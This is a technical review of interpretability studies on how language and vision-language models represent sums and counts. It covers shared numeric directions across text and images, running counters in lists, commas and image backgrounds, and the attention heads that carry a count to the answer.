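Researchers often compare two sets of activations with a similarity score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers within each set, such as 52 and 53 or 52 and 90, then correlates the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but compares inner products, which depend on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them.

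Neither score changes if someone rotates one set of activations. Suppose a model with only two directions placed the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) for typed sums, and at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) for pictured ones. All the distances agree, so RSA gives a perfect score. But the typed numbers increase along the first direction and the pictured ones along the second, and an edit that turns a typed 2 into a 3 would not turn a pictured 2 into a 3. In general, for any rotation *Q* and any vectors *x* and *y*:

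‖*Qx* − *Qy*‖ = ‖*x* − *y*‖ and (*Qx*) · (*Qy*) = *x* · *y*

The two scores use only distances and inner products, so a high score cannot show whether typed and pictured sums share the same directions or only the same shape. A high score may also reflect the output. Just before a model writes 52, it is preparing the digit 5 in both conditions, so its late-layer activations will be similar even if it represented the number in two unrelated ways in earlier layers.

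### Reusing directions and converting between them

The first intervention tests whether the directions themselves are the same. The researchers edited pictured sums along the 22 directions learned from typed sums, and the other way round. The donor and receiver runs both came from the condition under test, and only the directions came from elsewhere. Some conditions are harder to edit than others, so the researchers put the result on a scale set by the condition's own directions and by random ones:

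recovery = (success with reused directions − success with random directions) / (success with own directions − success with random directions)

If the condition's own directions succeed 70% of the time, random ones 2% and reused ones 36%, the recovery is 34/68, or 50%.

Within the same format, directions learned from one operation worked fairly well for the other, with an average recovery of 77.3%. Between text and images, recovery averaged 53.2% when the operation stayed the same and 45.5% over all eight cross-format pairs of conditions. Directions learned from images worked better on typed sums (57.7%) than directions learned from typed sums did on images (33.4%). So the two formats share only some of their directions.

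The second intervention asks whether the numbers have the same arrangement in both formats. In typed sums, going from 31 to 52 changes the 22 coordinates by certain amounts. The researchers looked for one rotation *Q* and one scale factor *α* that convert any such change into the corresponding change in the 22 coordinates for pictured sums:

change (pictured) ≈ *α* · *Q* · change (typed)

They fitted *Q* and *α* on some expressions and tested them on others, by applying the converted change to a pictured sum along the directions learned from pictured sums. These were the recoveries for pairs with the same operation:

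| From → to | Direct reuse | Rotation only | Rotation and scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed → pictured addition | 30.3% | 53.1% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| Typed → pictured subtraction | 53.4% | 81.1% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Pictured → typed addition | 59.9% | 70.4% | 95.0% | 100.1% |
| Pictured → typed subtraction | 69.2% | 82.8% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 96.3% |

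A rotation and one scale factor align the text and image representations of the numbers almost as well as an unrestricted linear map, which could also stretch them unevenly or skew them. The relative spacing of the numbers is therefore nearly the same in text and images.

The rise from 53.2% to 91.4% is less dramatic than it looks, because the converted edit uses the tested condition's own directions and borrows only the size and direction of the change within them, whereas direct reuse leaves those directions out. The need for a rotation is also partly an artefact of the method. The search can place its 22 axes in any orientation within the subspace it finds, so two runs on the same condition would probably need a rotation between them as well. For the same reason, the recovery of only 0.6% by rescaling without a rotation means little. The conditions appear to use different directions, since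 direct reuse fails, but to share an arrangement, since the conversion succeeds.

The scale factor from text to pictures was 0.64 for addition and 0.66 for subtraction, so the step from one number to another is smaller in pictured sums. From pictures to text it was 1.28 and 1.27, lower than the roughly 1.54 that inverting 0.65 would give, because noise shrinks the scale in both fits. Together, the two fits suggest that steps in pictures are about 0.7 times as long as in text. Smaller steps may be one reason why directions learned from text transfer poorly to pictures, but the study does not establish why they are smaller.

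The conversions can also be chained. One can fit a conversion from typed addition to pictured subtraction directly, or convert typed addition to pictured addition and then to pictured subtraction. For pairs of this kind, direct conversions recovered 80.7% and chained conversions 79.9%. Chaining should have lost much more if each conversion had only exploited quirks of its own pair of conditions.

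### The digit being written and the digit after it

The arrangement might match across conditions only because the model is about to write the same digit in each one. *Beyond the Readout* tests this by dividing each learned subspace into two parts.

Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, so its output layer has ten readout directions for digits. The choice between digits depends on the differences between these directions, which span nine dimensions. The researchers rotated the axes of each 22-dimensional subspace until nine of them contained all of its overlap with those nine dimensions. The other 13 axes are perpendicular to the digit readout, so a change along them has no direct effect on the output layer's choice of digit, although the few layers after layer 43 could still turn it into a change that does.

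The swaps depend on the small overlap between the learned subspaces and the digit readout. When the researchers removed the digit readout from the subspaces, the swaps' success rate fell from 69.5–86.5% to below 1% in every condition. Removing nine random directions instead left it at 33.9–79.1%. However, the paper's overlap figures imply that, on average, only about a quarter of each of the nine readout axes (by squared length) lies within the digit readout, so these axes may carry other information too.

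The hidden directions still encode the number. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer from 0 to 99 and used 80 of the answers to fit the conversion from one condition to another. They then converted the averages for the other 20 and matched each to the closest of those 20 in the second condition. The match was correct in 75.5% of cases, against 5% by chance. Thirteen random directions that are also perpendicular to the readout reached 38.3%, so information about the number is widespread in the activations but more concentrated in the learned directions. The 20 test numbers were left out only when fitting the conversion, and the earlier search for the subspaces had used the full range.

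Swapping only the hidden part made the model write the donor's full answer in 3% to 6% of cases. The researchers suspected that this part matters one step later, and tested this with donor answers that share a first digit. For example, if the receiver run is "17 + 14", with the answer 31, they might take the readout part of the edit from a run whose answer is 52 and the hidden part from a run whose answer is 57. Both parts then correspond to the same first digit, 5, but to different second digits.

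When both parts came from the run for 52, the model wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. With the mixed edit, it wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. These percentages are averages over many pairs like 52 and 57. The probability of the first digit was 96% either way. When the hidden part came from an unrelated number, the model wrote 57 in 8.9% of cases.

In a follow-up, the researchers made the same edits once, supplied the first digit themselves, and let the model continue with no further changes. The probabilities of the next digit were:

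| Source of the edit | Next digit 2 | Next digit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts from 52 | 82.4% | 1.0% |
| Readout part from 52, hidden part from 57 | 4.0% | 73.7% |
| Readout part from 52, hidden part unchanged | 13.2% | 8.7% |

With the mixed edit, the model's top prediction was the digit from the hidden part in 77.6% of cases. The edit can reach the new position only through attention. To trace this, the researchers compared the edit's effect on the digit readout with the natural difference between a run for 57 and a run for 52. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.11 at layer 44, 0.72 at layer 45 and 0.85 in the final layer. The layers after 44 therefore convert the hidden number into a written digit when the model is due to write that digit.

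The researchers also tried pairs in which both digits differ, such as 52 and 67. In 51.6% of cases, the model combined the first digit of one number with the second digit of the other, which gives 57 in this example. The ordinary edit, which takes both parts from one number, succeeded in 74.5% of cases for such pairs.

*Beyond the Readout* interprets the hidden part as an abstract number that the model computes in advance and then writes out. The evidence for computing in advance is strong, since the second digit is already in place before the model writes the first, but the evidence that the number is abstract is weaker. All the swaps measure which digits the model writes, and a model that had only planned its next digit would behave the same way. When the researchers asked the model only to repeat a number, as in "Repeat this number: 43 =", the hidden directions held much the same arrangement.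 They therefore seem to represent a number the model is about to write, whether or not it computed that number. One could test whether they represent more than this by asking a question that uses the result, such as what is two more than 17 + 35, and checking whether swapping in 57 leads to 59.

### A second model and the limits of the evidence

The researchers repeated part of the study on Ministral-3-14B, a 40-layer model from Mistral. They used layer 37 and a subspace of 32 directions, of which 9 overlap with the digit readout and 23 are hidden. Swaps gave much weaker control over the answer than in Gemma, producing the donor's complete number in 29.9% to 40.1% of cases, depending on the condition. However, the hidden directions matched numbers across conditions better than Gemma's did, with 93.4% accuracy among 20 candidates. Random hidden directions reached 72.3%, so information about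 the number is spread more widely through Ministral's activations.

The test with two numbers that share a first digit showed the same pattern at lower rates. When both parts came from one number, the model chose that number's second digit in 38.9% of cases. After the researchers replaced only the hidden part, the model chose that digit in 5.3% of cases and the other number's digit in 38.9%. The probability of the first digit fell by less than one percentage point. The replication did not repeat the comparison between direct reuse and converted edits, so the figures of 53.2% and 91.4% come only from Gemma 4 12B.

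Both models worked on whole numbers up to 99, and the main tests used only addition and subtraction. All the pictures used the same clean type, size and position, so the results may not carry over to handwriting or a photographed receipt. The restriction to correct answers probably changed little for Ministral, which got more than 99% of the expressions right in every condition. But it means the study cannot explain errors like those Qwen2-VL-7B made on pictured problems.

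Gemma 4 12B handled typed multiplication problems differently from addition. Its activations first encoded the product's approximate size and only later its exact value, and swaps controlled the answer less well. In some layers the researchers could replace an intermediate result almost perfectly, but the final answer often did not change to match. There may be no single layer and set of directions that holds a finished product the way layer 43 holds a sum.

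### What happens before the result is ready

By layer 43 of 48, Gemma 4 has already finished most of its calculation. An appendix to *Beyond the Readout* tracks the result through earlier layers. For typed sums, probes find only a weak trace of the answer until about layer 35, where their accuracy rises sharply. The circle for the last digit is missing at layer 34, begins to form at layer 35, is clear by layer 38 and is most stable from layer 42 to 44. Pictured sums follow the same course at about the same depth. Swaps have the strongest effect at the last position, although probes can also read the answer at earlier positions in typed prompts.

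This timing fits a model that processes text and images separately and combines them in the late layers. But the study examines only the result and does not trace the two input numbers, so it does not show whether the same attention heads and neurons add 17 and 35 in both formats. The low overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the question and the last position suggests that many of these heads and neurons differ, at least in the three older models.

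Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, studied earlier stages of the computation in Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model with 34 language layers. They trained the same kind of features as the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced which features influence which others, and grouped those with similar roles by hand.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a simple unfinished sum such as "1 + 2". In the lower layers, the image tokens activated features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. In the middle layers, features for the numeral 3, the answer, were active. The researchers also found a feature that responds to charts, mostly near the value 3 on the axis, and features that respond to groups of three objects. In higher layers, a group of features responded to mathematical operations in general. Overall, features that combine how a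 thing looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the addition with visual features, because a visual feature for 3 appears in the middle layers. In an appendix, they propose that general features for mathematical operations do the addition. The traced features are compatible with both accounts. They acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish features that take part in a calculation from features that represent its result. In the intervention they describe in detail, they replace the visual features of Mars with those of Earth, which changes the planet the model names. They report no such test for the sum.

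## Where the running count is stored in lists and images

A list of five apples or a picture of five squares contains no numeral, so the model has to compute the number from the items. It might do this in one step, by combining information from every item at the last position. Or it might keep a running count, so that the third apple's activations represent 3, the fourth apple's represent 4, and the last apple's represent the total.

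Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for a running count in text and in images. Their main models were the text-only Qwen2.5-7B and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both with 28 language layers. The text inputs were comma-separated lists of one to nine fruits, with the question either before or after the list. The images showed one to nine coloured shapes on a plain background. For the interventions, each shape was the size of one patch.

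The models were much less accurate on images than on lists. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted every list of identical fruits correctly, but it counted only 31% to 44% of the images of identical shapes correctly, depending on how and where the researchers asked the question. When every shape was different, its accuracy was 76% to 88%. The image results therefore come from a model that often miscounts.

### Reading a count with CountScope

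Hasani and colleagues first tried the logit lens and a refinement that trains a small translator for each layer. Both gave unreliable results for numbers, especially in the vision-language models, probably because these models move a number into the readout directions only in very late layers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of a repeated word. The lens first showed a digit 87.5% of the way through the layers, although probes could decode the count from much earlier layers.

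The replacement, CountScope, uses the model itself to read the activations. To find out what the third apple in a list of five represents, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on the list and save the third apple's activations at every layer.
2. Write a second, very short prompt with one placeholder item and a question about how many items there are.
3. Run the model on this prompt, and replace the placeholder's activations at each layer with the saved ones.
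4. Record the probability of each number in the model's answer.

The short prompt contains one item, so without the copied activations the model should answer 1. If it answers 3 with them, the apple's activations contained a 3 in a form the rest of the model can use to answer. Unlike a probe, CountScope involves no training, so it cannot learn to count by itself. However, it shows only what the copied activations do in the short prompt, and the model may use them differently when it answers a question about the original list.

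### The causal influence score

Several of the experiments test a hypothesis that predicts a particular answer after an edit. Hasani and colleagues measure success with a causal influence score (CI), which compares the receiver run before and after the edit:

CI = ½ · [(*P*after(predicted) − *P*before(predicted)) + (*P*before(original) − *P*after(original))]

Here "predicted" is the answer the hypothesis predicts, and "original" is the model's answer without the edit. Suppose the receiver's list has three apples and the edit should change the answer to 5. If the edit raises the probability of 5 from 0.02 to 0.72 and lowers the probability of 3 from 0.90 to 0.10, the score is the average of the two changes, (0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75. The score is 1 for a perfect edit and 0 for an edit with no effect.

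The score also rises when an edit only makes the original answer less likely. If the probability of 3 fell from 1.00 to 0.54 and the probability of 5 stayed at zero, the score would still be 0.23. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless the predicted answer became more likely.

### What each item contains

Hasani and colleagues tested which part of the input contains the count by setting the activations of one part to zero. Zeroing the list or the image lowered the probability of the right number by 0.65 on average for text and 0.73 for images. Zeroing the question lowered it by 0.03 for text and 0.05 for images. The 0.65 and 0.73 averages are based on the paper's results for each count, but its main text gives them the other way round.

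Later layers don't normally receive a block of zeros, so part of the drop may be general damage. Swapping activations between two inputs avoids this problem. When the researchers replaced the list or image activations with those from an input with a different number of items, the answer tended to match that input's count, with scores of 0.61 for text and 0.57 for images. Swapping the question's activations scored 0.02 for text and 0.03 for images. Within a list, the last item matters most. Erasing it alone lowered the probability of the right number by 0.95 on average.

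CountScope then gave a reading for each item. The table shows the probability that the model answered with the item's position in the sequence, such as 4 for the fourth item. The text prompts began with the question, and the photographs came from COCO, a public image collection.

| Item | Identical fruits | Different fruits | Identical shapes in an image | Objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
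| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | | |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | | |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | | |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | | |

The pattern is nearly perfect for identical fruits. With different fruits it holds only through the fifth, and later fruits most often read as 5. In images it is irregular even for small numbers. The fourth shape read as 5 more often than as 4 (0.49 against 0.34), and the fourth object in a photograph usually read as 3. Hasani and colleagues report that the vision-language models became less sensitive to the count beyond five objects, while the text models kept their performance up to ten.

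The model keeps a separate count for each type of item in a list. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the activations at the last item of each group encoded 2, 3 and 4, not the items' places in the list, which are 2, 5 and 9. A list of identical fruits can't be used to distinguish count from place, because the two are the same for every item.

The count can also restart. If a list has two apples, then three oranges, then four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4, not 6. A single different fruit between the apples does not restart the count. When the count does restart, the model would have to add the separate groups to answer correctly, because the count at the last apple covers only the last group.

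The researchers could also shift an item's count by steering. They subtracted the average activation of third items from that of sixth items, then added the difference to the activation of a third apple in layers 21 to 26. This moved the model's answer towards the one it would give if that apple were the sixth. For shifts of one to four places, the scores were 0.60 to 0.85 in text and 0.25 to 0.62 in images. Differences learned from lists of fruits also worked on lists of animals, with an average score of 0.72, so the direction that raises the count does not depend much on what the model is counting.

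### Small counts in earlier layers, larger ones later

Hasani and colleagues tested how the count develops with depth by copying activations only up to a certain layer and letting the model compute the remaining layers in the short prompt. In a context of nine items, the counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16, in both the text and the vision-language model. The average activations for small numbers also separate in earlier layers than those for large numbers.

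A running count would produce this order. Each layer's attention reads what earlier positions held after the previous layer, so the fourth apple can represent 4 only in a later layer than the one where the third apple first represents 3. Counts 1 to 9 appear over about 11 layers, or roughly 1.4 layers per item. At that rate, a model with 28 layers would run out of layers before it reached 20 items.

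Hasani and colleagues conclude that a transformer's depth limits how far it can count. This is plausible for these models, but it cannot be the whole explanation in general. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. The median model usually gave the exact number for up to 50 items, and the best model did so for up to 627. Models that count hundreds of items probably combine groups of items in parallel as well as adding them one by one.

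### Continuing from another list's total

The best evidence for a running counter comes from an experiment that Hasani and colleagues call continued counting. They copied the activations of the last *k* items of a donor list over those of the first *k* items of a receiver list, then let the model process the rest of the receiver list as usual.

Suppose the donor list has five apples, the receiver list has four, and *k* is 2. The activations of the donor's fourth and fifth apples replace those of the receiver's first two. If the receiver's third apple takes its count from the apple before it, it should read as 6, and the fourth apple should read as 7. In general, the predicted answer is:

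answer = (donor's total) + (receiver's total) − *k*

A model that simply tallied the receiver's items would answer 4, and one that copied the donor's total would answer 5. The prediction of 7 fits neither of these methods. CountScope showed the expected continuation on the item after the copied ones, and the final answers gave these scores:

| Prompt | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
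| Text, question first | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Text, question last | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Image, task in the opening instructions | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Image, question after the image | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

In text with the question first, the evidence is strong when the researchers copied two or three items. Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer with a probability of 0.82 for two items and 1.00 for three. The score is lower for three items than for two, partly because of how it is defined. If the donor has exactly three items, the predicted answer equals the receiver's own total, so the score is always zero. Copying a single item did not work, as the predicted answer had a probability of 0.00. The score of 0.23 came entirely from the original answer becoming less likely.

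With the question last, the effect nearly disappears, although Qwen2.5-7B counts lists of identical fruits equally well in both formats (92%). The model may therefore count differently when the list comes before any mention of counting. The clean readings for fruits in the table above also come from prompts with the question first, so the evidence for a running counter is strongest when the model has already been told to count.

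When Hasani and colleagues swapped only the last item of two lists, the answer tended to match the donor's total if the donor list was longer. If the donor list was shorter, the answer tended to be one less than the receiver's total, which is the count on the receiver's second-to-last item. They infer that the model outputs the largest count it finds across the items. For a single swapped item, the scores were 0.25 to 0.54 in text with the question first and 0.66 to 0.82 in images.

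Other groups have tested whether text models carry a count forward, with mixed results. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items in a long sequence with those from a sequence of a different length. A model that carries a count forward should then continue from the second sequence's count. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Control edits had no effect.

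Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through about 10,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked how many there were. When Qwen3-8B answered without written reasoning, a linear probe could decode each record's running number (R² of 0.91). Steering that number at the last record did not reliably change the answer, but this test used only ten prompts per model, each with three records. At the position where the model answers, some attention heads attended to most of the records at once. Switching off 32 of these heads changed the count by 55% on average, compared with 4% for random heads. When items are far apart, the model seems to gather them at the answer position, even though each one carries a decodable running number.

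### Commas as counters

Each comma in a list can also hold a summary of everything before it. Hasani and colleagues applied CountScope to the commas and found that, from the second on, each usually reads as the number of the item that follows. In lists of identical fruits, for instance, the third comma reads as 4 with a probability of 0.95. In lists of different fruits, the second to eighth commas all read this way with a probability of at least 0.90. The fruits stop giving the right number after the fifth, so the commas are more reliable for finding the count.

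Hasani and colleagues then replaced the activations at every comma with those at the first comma. In lists of identical fruits, this lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.26 for three items, 0.83 for five, and at least 0.97 for six to nine. They call the commas a shortcut for counting.

Without commas, Qwen2.5-7B counted 97% to 100% of lists of identical fruits correctly, slightly more than with them, while Llama 3's accuracy fell to between 19% and 25%. But when the researchers replaced only some of the commas with other separators, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped to 8%. Venkatesh also found that the effect of commas varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly counted ten repeated words separated by commas but not by spaces, while Qwen2.5-7B counted both correctly.

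The continued-counting experiment suggests that both the items and the commas store the running count. With two items copied, Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer with probability 0.58 when the researchers copied only the fruits, 0.23 when they copied only the comma, and 0.82 when they copied both.

### Counts in the empty parts of an image

An image has no commas, but its empty patches may play a similar role. Hasani and colleagues copied either the patches with objects or the background patches into CountScope and recorded the average probability of the right total, for images with one to five objects:

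| Image size in patches | Object patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Background patches give a better reading of the count than object patches, except in the smallest images, which have little background. Part of this advantage may come from the number of background patches. A 10 × 10 image with five objects has 95 of them, so if the researchers copied them all together, they transferred far more vectors than they did for the objects. The count signal was stronger in background patches in the earlier language layers and in object patches in the deeper ones.

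Empty patches can hold a count because patches exchange information in the vision encoder. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), 28 of the 32 layers in that model's encoder let a patch attend only to patches in its own 8 × 8 window. The other four let it attend to every patch in the image, so an empty corner can receive information about all the shapes.

A few patches may matter more than the rest. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that three to five tokens per image typically have unusually large values when they leave the encoder, and receive about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens. If some of them lie on the background and summarise the whole picture, they could account for part of the background's signal.

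### Does the model count objects one by one?

In text, if the count can be transferred, it is fairly safe to infer that the model counts this way, because the third apple's activations can represent 3 only if the language layers worked it out from the tokens before it. In images, the encoder could have supplied the number instead. The language layers receive image tokens from left to right and top to bottom, and the counts in Hasani and colleagues' images tend to rise in that order. This could mean that the language layers add one at each object, or that each object's token already contains its place in the order when it arrives.

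There is good evidence that the encoder provides much of this information. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to read the number of objects from early encoder layers across the vision-language models they examined. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticise CountScope for relying on simple synthetic images, because a probe on such images can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the input. CountScope trains no probe, so the criticism of probing does not apply to it directly. But if the count already exists before the first language layer, it is harder to claim that the language layers compute it.

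The encoder may also supply the order of the objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that a vision-language model listed four objects in a 2 × 2 grid in reading order every time, and that such models use internal position labels to tell objects apart. A label meaning "third object" would look much like a count of 3. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the tokens of two coloured squares did not reliably change which one a model treated as the left one, but swapping the background around them as well did. Order information from the encoder therefore extends into the background, as Hasani and colleagues' count signal does.

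Some irregular readings in images also suggest that the count is not purely sequential. The fourth shape often reads as 5, although attention in the language layers cannot pass information back to it from the fifth. The 5 could come from the encoder, from noise or from the test method. In at least some of the image tests, the researchers copied a 3 × 3 block of patches around each object. The bottom row of that block comes later in the reading order, so it may already have received information about the fifth shape.

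Continued counting is harder to explain unless the language layers do some counting. If each object arrived at those layers with a fixed number, the objects after the copied ones would keep their own numbers, and the model would not be expected to continue from the donor's total. Yet for two or three copied objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the continued total with a probability of about one half. The original answer kept a probability of 0.27 to 0.40, so the counter in images is at best partial. The delay before counts become readable, up to about layer 16, also suggests that the language layers do some of the counting, though they might only be converting the encoder's count into a form the model can report.

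Drawing lines that divide each image into four regions also helps. In Hasani and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10.0% to 50.4%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning on undivided images gave only 15.3%. They attribute the gain to a counter that restarts in each region, but the lines might equally help the encoder group the objects.

A more direct test would block attention between image tokens in the language layers while the model counts. If 3 could still be decoded from the third shape's tokens, the number would have to come from the encoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that removing attention between image tokens in these layers lowers scores on benchmarks that depend on fine visual detail, so the layers exchange useful information between parts of an image.

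## Attention heads that carry a count from the image to the answer

Only attention can carry a count from the image tokens to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In *Counting Circuits*, Che and colleagues looked for the layers and attention heads that move the count, and found a plausible route. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Hasani and colleagues also studied. Che and colleagues also make the bolder claim, on weaker evidence, that the model uses many of the same heads for other visual reasoning, and that training it to count therefore improves its reasoning more generally.

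### What an attention head does

Each of the model's 28 language layers has 28 attention heads, 784 in all. At every position in the row, a head computes a score *s* for that position and each earlier one, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(*j*) = exp(*s*(*j*)) / (sum of exp(*s*(*k*)) over all these positions *k*)

The head then computes a vector of 128 values from the residual stream at each of those positions and uses the weights to average these vectors. A matrix converts the average to 3,584 values, the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. A head at the last position with 90% of its weight on image tokens therefore copies mostly from the picture, but the weights don't show what information it copies.

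### The route through the layers

For the test images, the researchers drew one to ten black dots on a white square. Each image token represents a 28-by-28-pixel block, and they centred each dot in its own block so that it fell within a single token. They made 100 pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They asked for only the number, so the first token of the reply was the answer.

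They then used activation patching. They copied the activations of one group of tokens at one layer, for example all the image tokens or the words of the question, from the five-dot picture's run (the donor) into the three-dot picture's run (the receiver). They report the overwrite rate, the share of pairs where the answer changes to the donor's count.

Copying the image tokens had a strong and steady effect before layer 15. From layer 15, this effect fell sharply, and copying the last prompt token, which marks the start of the model's reply, began to matter most. Its effect peaked at layer 23. Copying the question or the general instructions changed almost nothing, so the count seems to go straight from the image to the last token. The logit lens results are consistent with this, as the right number entered the top ten at the last token between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers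 27 and 28.

The high rate in the early layers is expected, because copying every image token amounts to replacing the picture. It also doesn't show whether the model already represents the number 5 or has yet to count five separate dots. The layer where the copying stops working is more informative, because later positions must have picked up the information by then. The copying stops working from about layer 15, and in Hasani and colleagues' experiments the counts one to nine became readable between about layers 5 and 16. The model therefore appears to start moving the count at about the time the count is ready.

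Che and colleagues trained a probe to read the number of objects from the average of the image tokens that cover objects, and its accuracy rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. In the later of these layers, the image tokens seem to contain a count that a probe can read but that the answer no longer depends on.

In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, too, the image tokens lost their effect and the last prompt token gained one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lost their effect, but the last prompt token did not gain one. That model counted 24% of the dot images correctly, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the researchers suspect that its training left the route from image to answer underdeveloped.

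### Reading one head at a time

To find the heads that carry the count to the answer, the researchers patched the output of one head at a time and measured how much this changed the difference between the two answers' logits. They count a head as important if its score exceeds 0.05, and report that 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) qualify. This seems inconsistent with their ranking, where the 20th head scores 0.054, so the two figures may come from different measurements. A few heads have much larger effects than the rest, with three in layer 26 scoring between 0.72 and 0.80 and only two others scoring above 0.3.

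HeadLens, the researchers' new tool, translates the output of one head into words. It works because a layer's attention output is a sum with one term per head:

attention output = sum of *h̃*(*i*) · *W* over the heads *i* = 1 to 28

Here *h̃*(*i*) is a list of 3,584 values that contains head *i*'s own 128 values in their usual place and zeros everywhere else, and *W* is the layer's output matrix. HeadLens takes a single term of this sum and passes it to the output layer through a translator:

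*p*(*i*) = softmax(*U* · *T*(*h̃*(*i*) · *W*) + *c*)

*U* contains the readout directions, *c* is a constant, and softmax turns the scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *T* is the translator, a matrix plus an offset, which the researchers trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's full attention output. They then looked at the ten most probable tokens for each head.

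An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translator for each head. In a comparison on images of coloured polygons, the top token it gave for a head matched the model's answer 41% of the time on average, compared with 16% for HeadLens. Che and colleagues argue that AttentionLens makes nearly every head appear to contribute, because each translator can pick up any trace of the answer in its head. HeadLens singles out a few heads, mainly in layer 26, which patching also identifies as the most important. However, its translator was trained on the combined output of 28 heads, and a single head's output is a different kind of input. The decoded words are therefore clues to what a head does, and the patching scores are better evidence that the head affects the answer.

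### Four groups of heads

The researchers sorted the heads by how much they matter, how much of their attention goes to the image, and what HeadLens decodes from them. These are six of the 20 most important heads:

| Head | Importance | Attention on image tokens | Right count in top ten tokens | Right count as top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
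| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.393 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 23, head 19 | 0.232 | 47% | 32% | 17% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.154 | 54% | 30% | 14% |

*Visual grounding heads* are mostly in layer 1. They attend to the objects, and their decoded tokens include many words for colours and shapes.

*Cross-modal routing heads* are mainly in layers 18 to 24 and move information from the image to the last position. One example is head 23 in layer 19. About half of its attention goes to the image, and for the example picture, its top token is the Chinese character for "three".

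*Counting aggregation heads* come later and attend less to the image. Head 26 in layer 26 gives image tokens only 3% of its attention, yet its top token is the right count 55% of the time. It must get the count from what earlier layers have added to the residual stream at text positions.

The researchers call two late heads *awareness heads*. Head 8 in layer 26 produces a "1" whenever the picture contains any object. Head 19 in layer 23 mostly produces digits, but its tokens include "no" and "unnecessary" for a single dot, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger counts. The researchers infer that this head estimates how hard the counting is. This is a guess based on the tokens, since they did not test whether changing the head affects anything related to difficulty. They give two different figures for how often the head's top token is the right count, 32.9% in the text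 and 17% in the table.

*Counting Circuits* doesn't clearly separate routing heads from aggregation heads. The main text describes routing heads as having many number words among their decoded tokens, while the appendix says they attend mostly to the image and don't directly encode a number. These definitions pick out different heads. Head 10 in layer 18 and head 1 in layer 16 matter more than any other heads that attend mainly to the image, but HeadLens finds the right count among their top ten decoded tokens only 13% and 10% of the time. A head that always produced the same number would score 10% on images with one to ten dots. So these heads write something that HeadLens can't read as a number, and a later step, perhaps in the feed-forward layers, turns it into one.

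These heads attend mostly to empty parts of the image, where Hasani and colleagues also found a count signal. Regions with objects receive only 13% of the image attention of head 10 in layer 18 and 11% of that of head 23 in layer 19. Both shares are still higher than the roughly 4% expected from an even spread of attention over an image with 144 tokens and an average of 5.5 dots.

The researchers infer the order of the steps from the heads' layers and from where they attend. They did not patch the connection between a routing head and an aggregation head, or test whether the 43 heads are enough for the model to count. They consider it infeasible to find a complete circuit in a model of this size, partly because other heads can take over when one fails. The division of labour between heads may also not be specific to counting. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of what models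 do when a picture conflicts with their general knowledge, early heads also redirect information and late heads write the answer.

### Small counts and larger ones

Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents small counts more distinctly than larger ones. Che and colleagues plotted its activations for the dot images with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep similar points together. Images with one, two, three and four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger counts overlapped.

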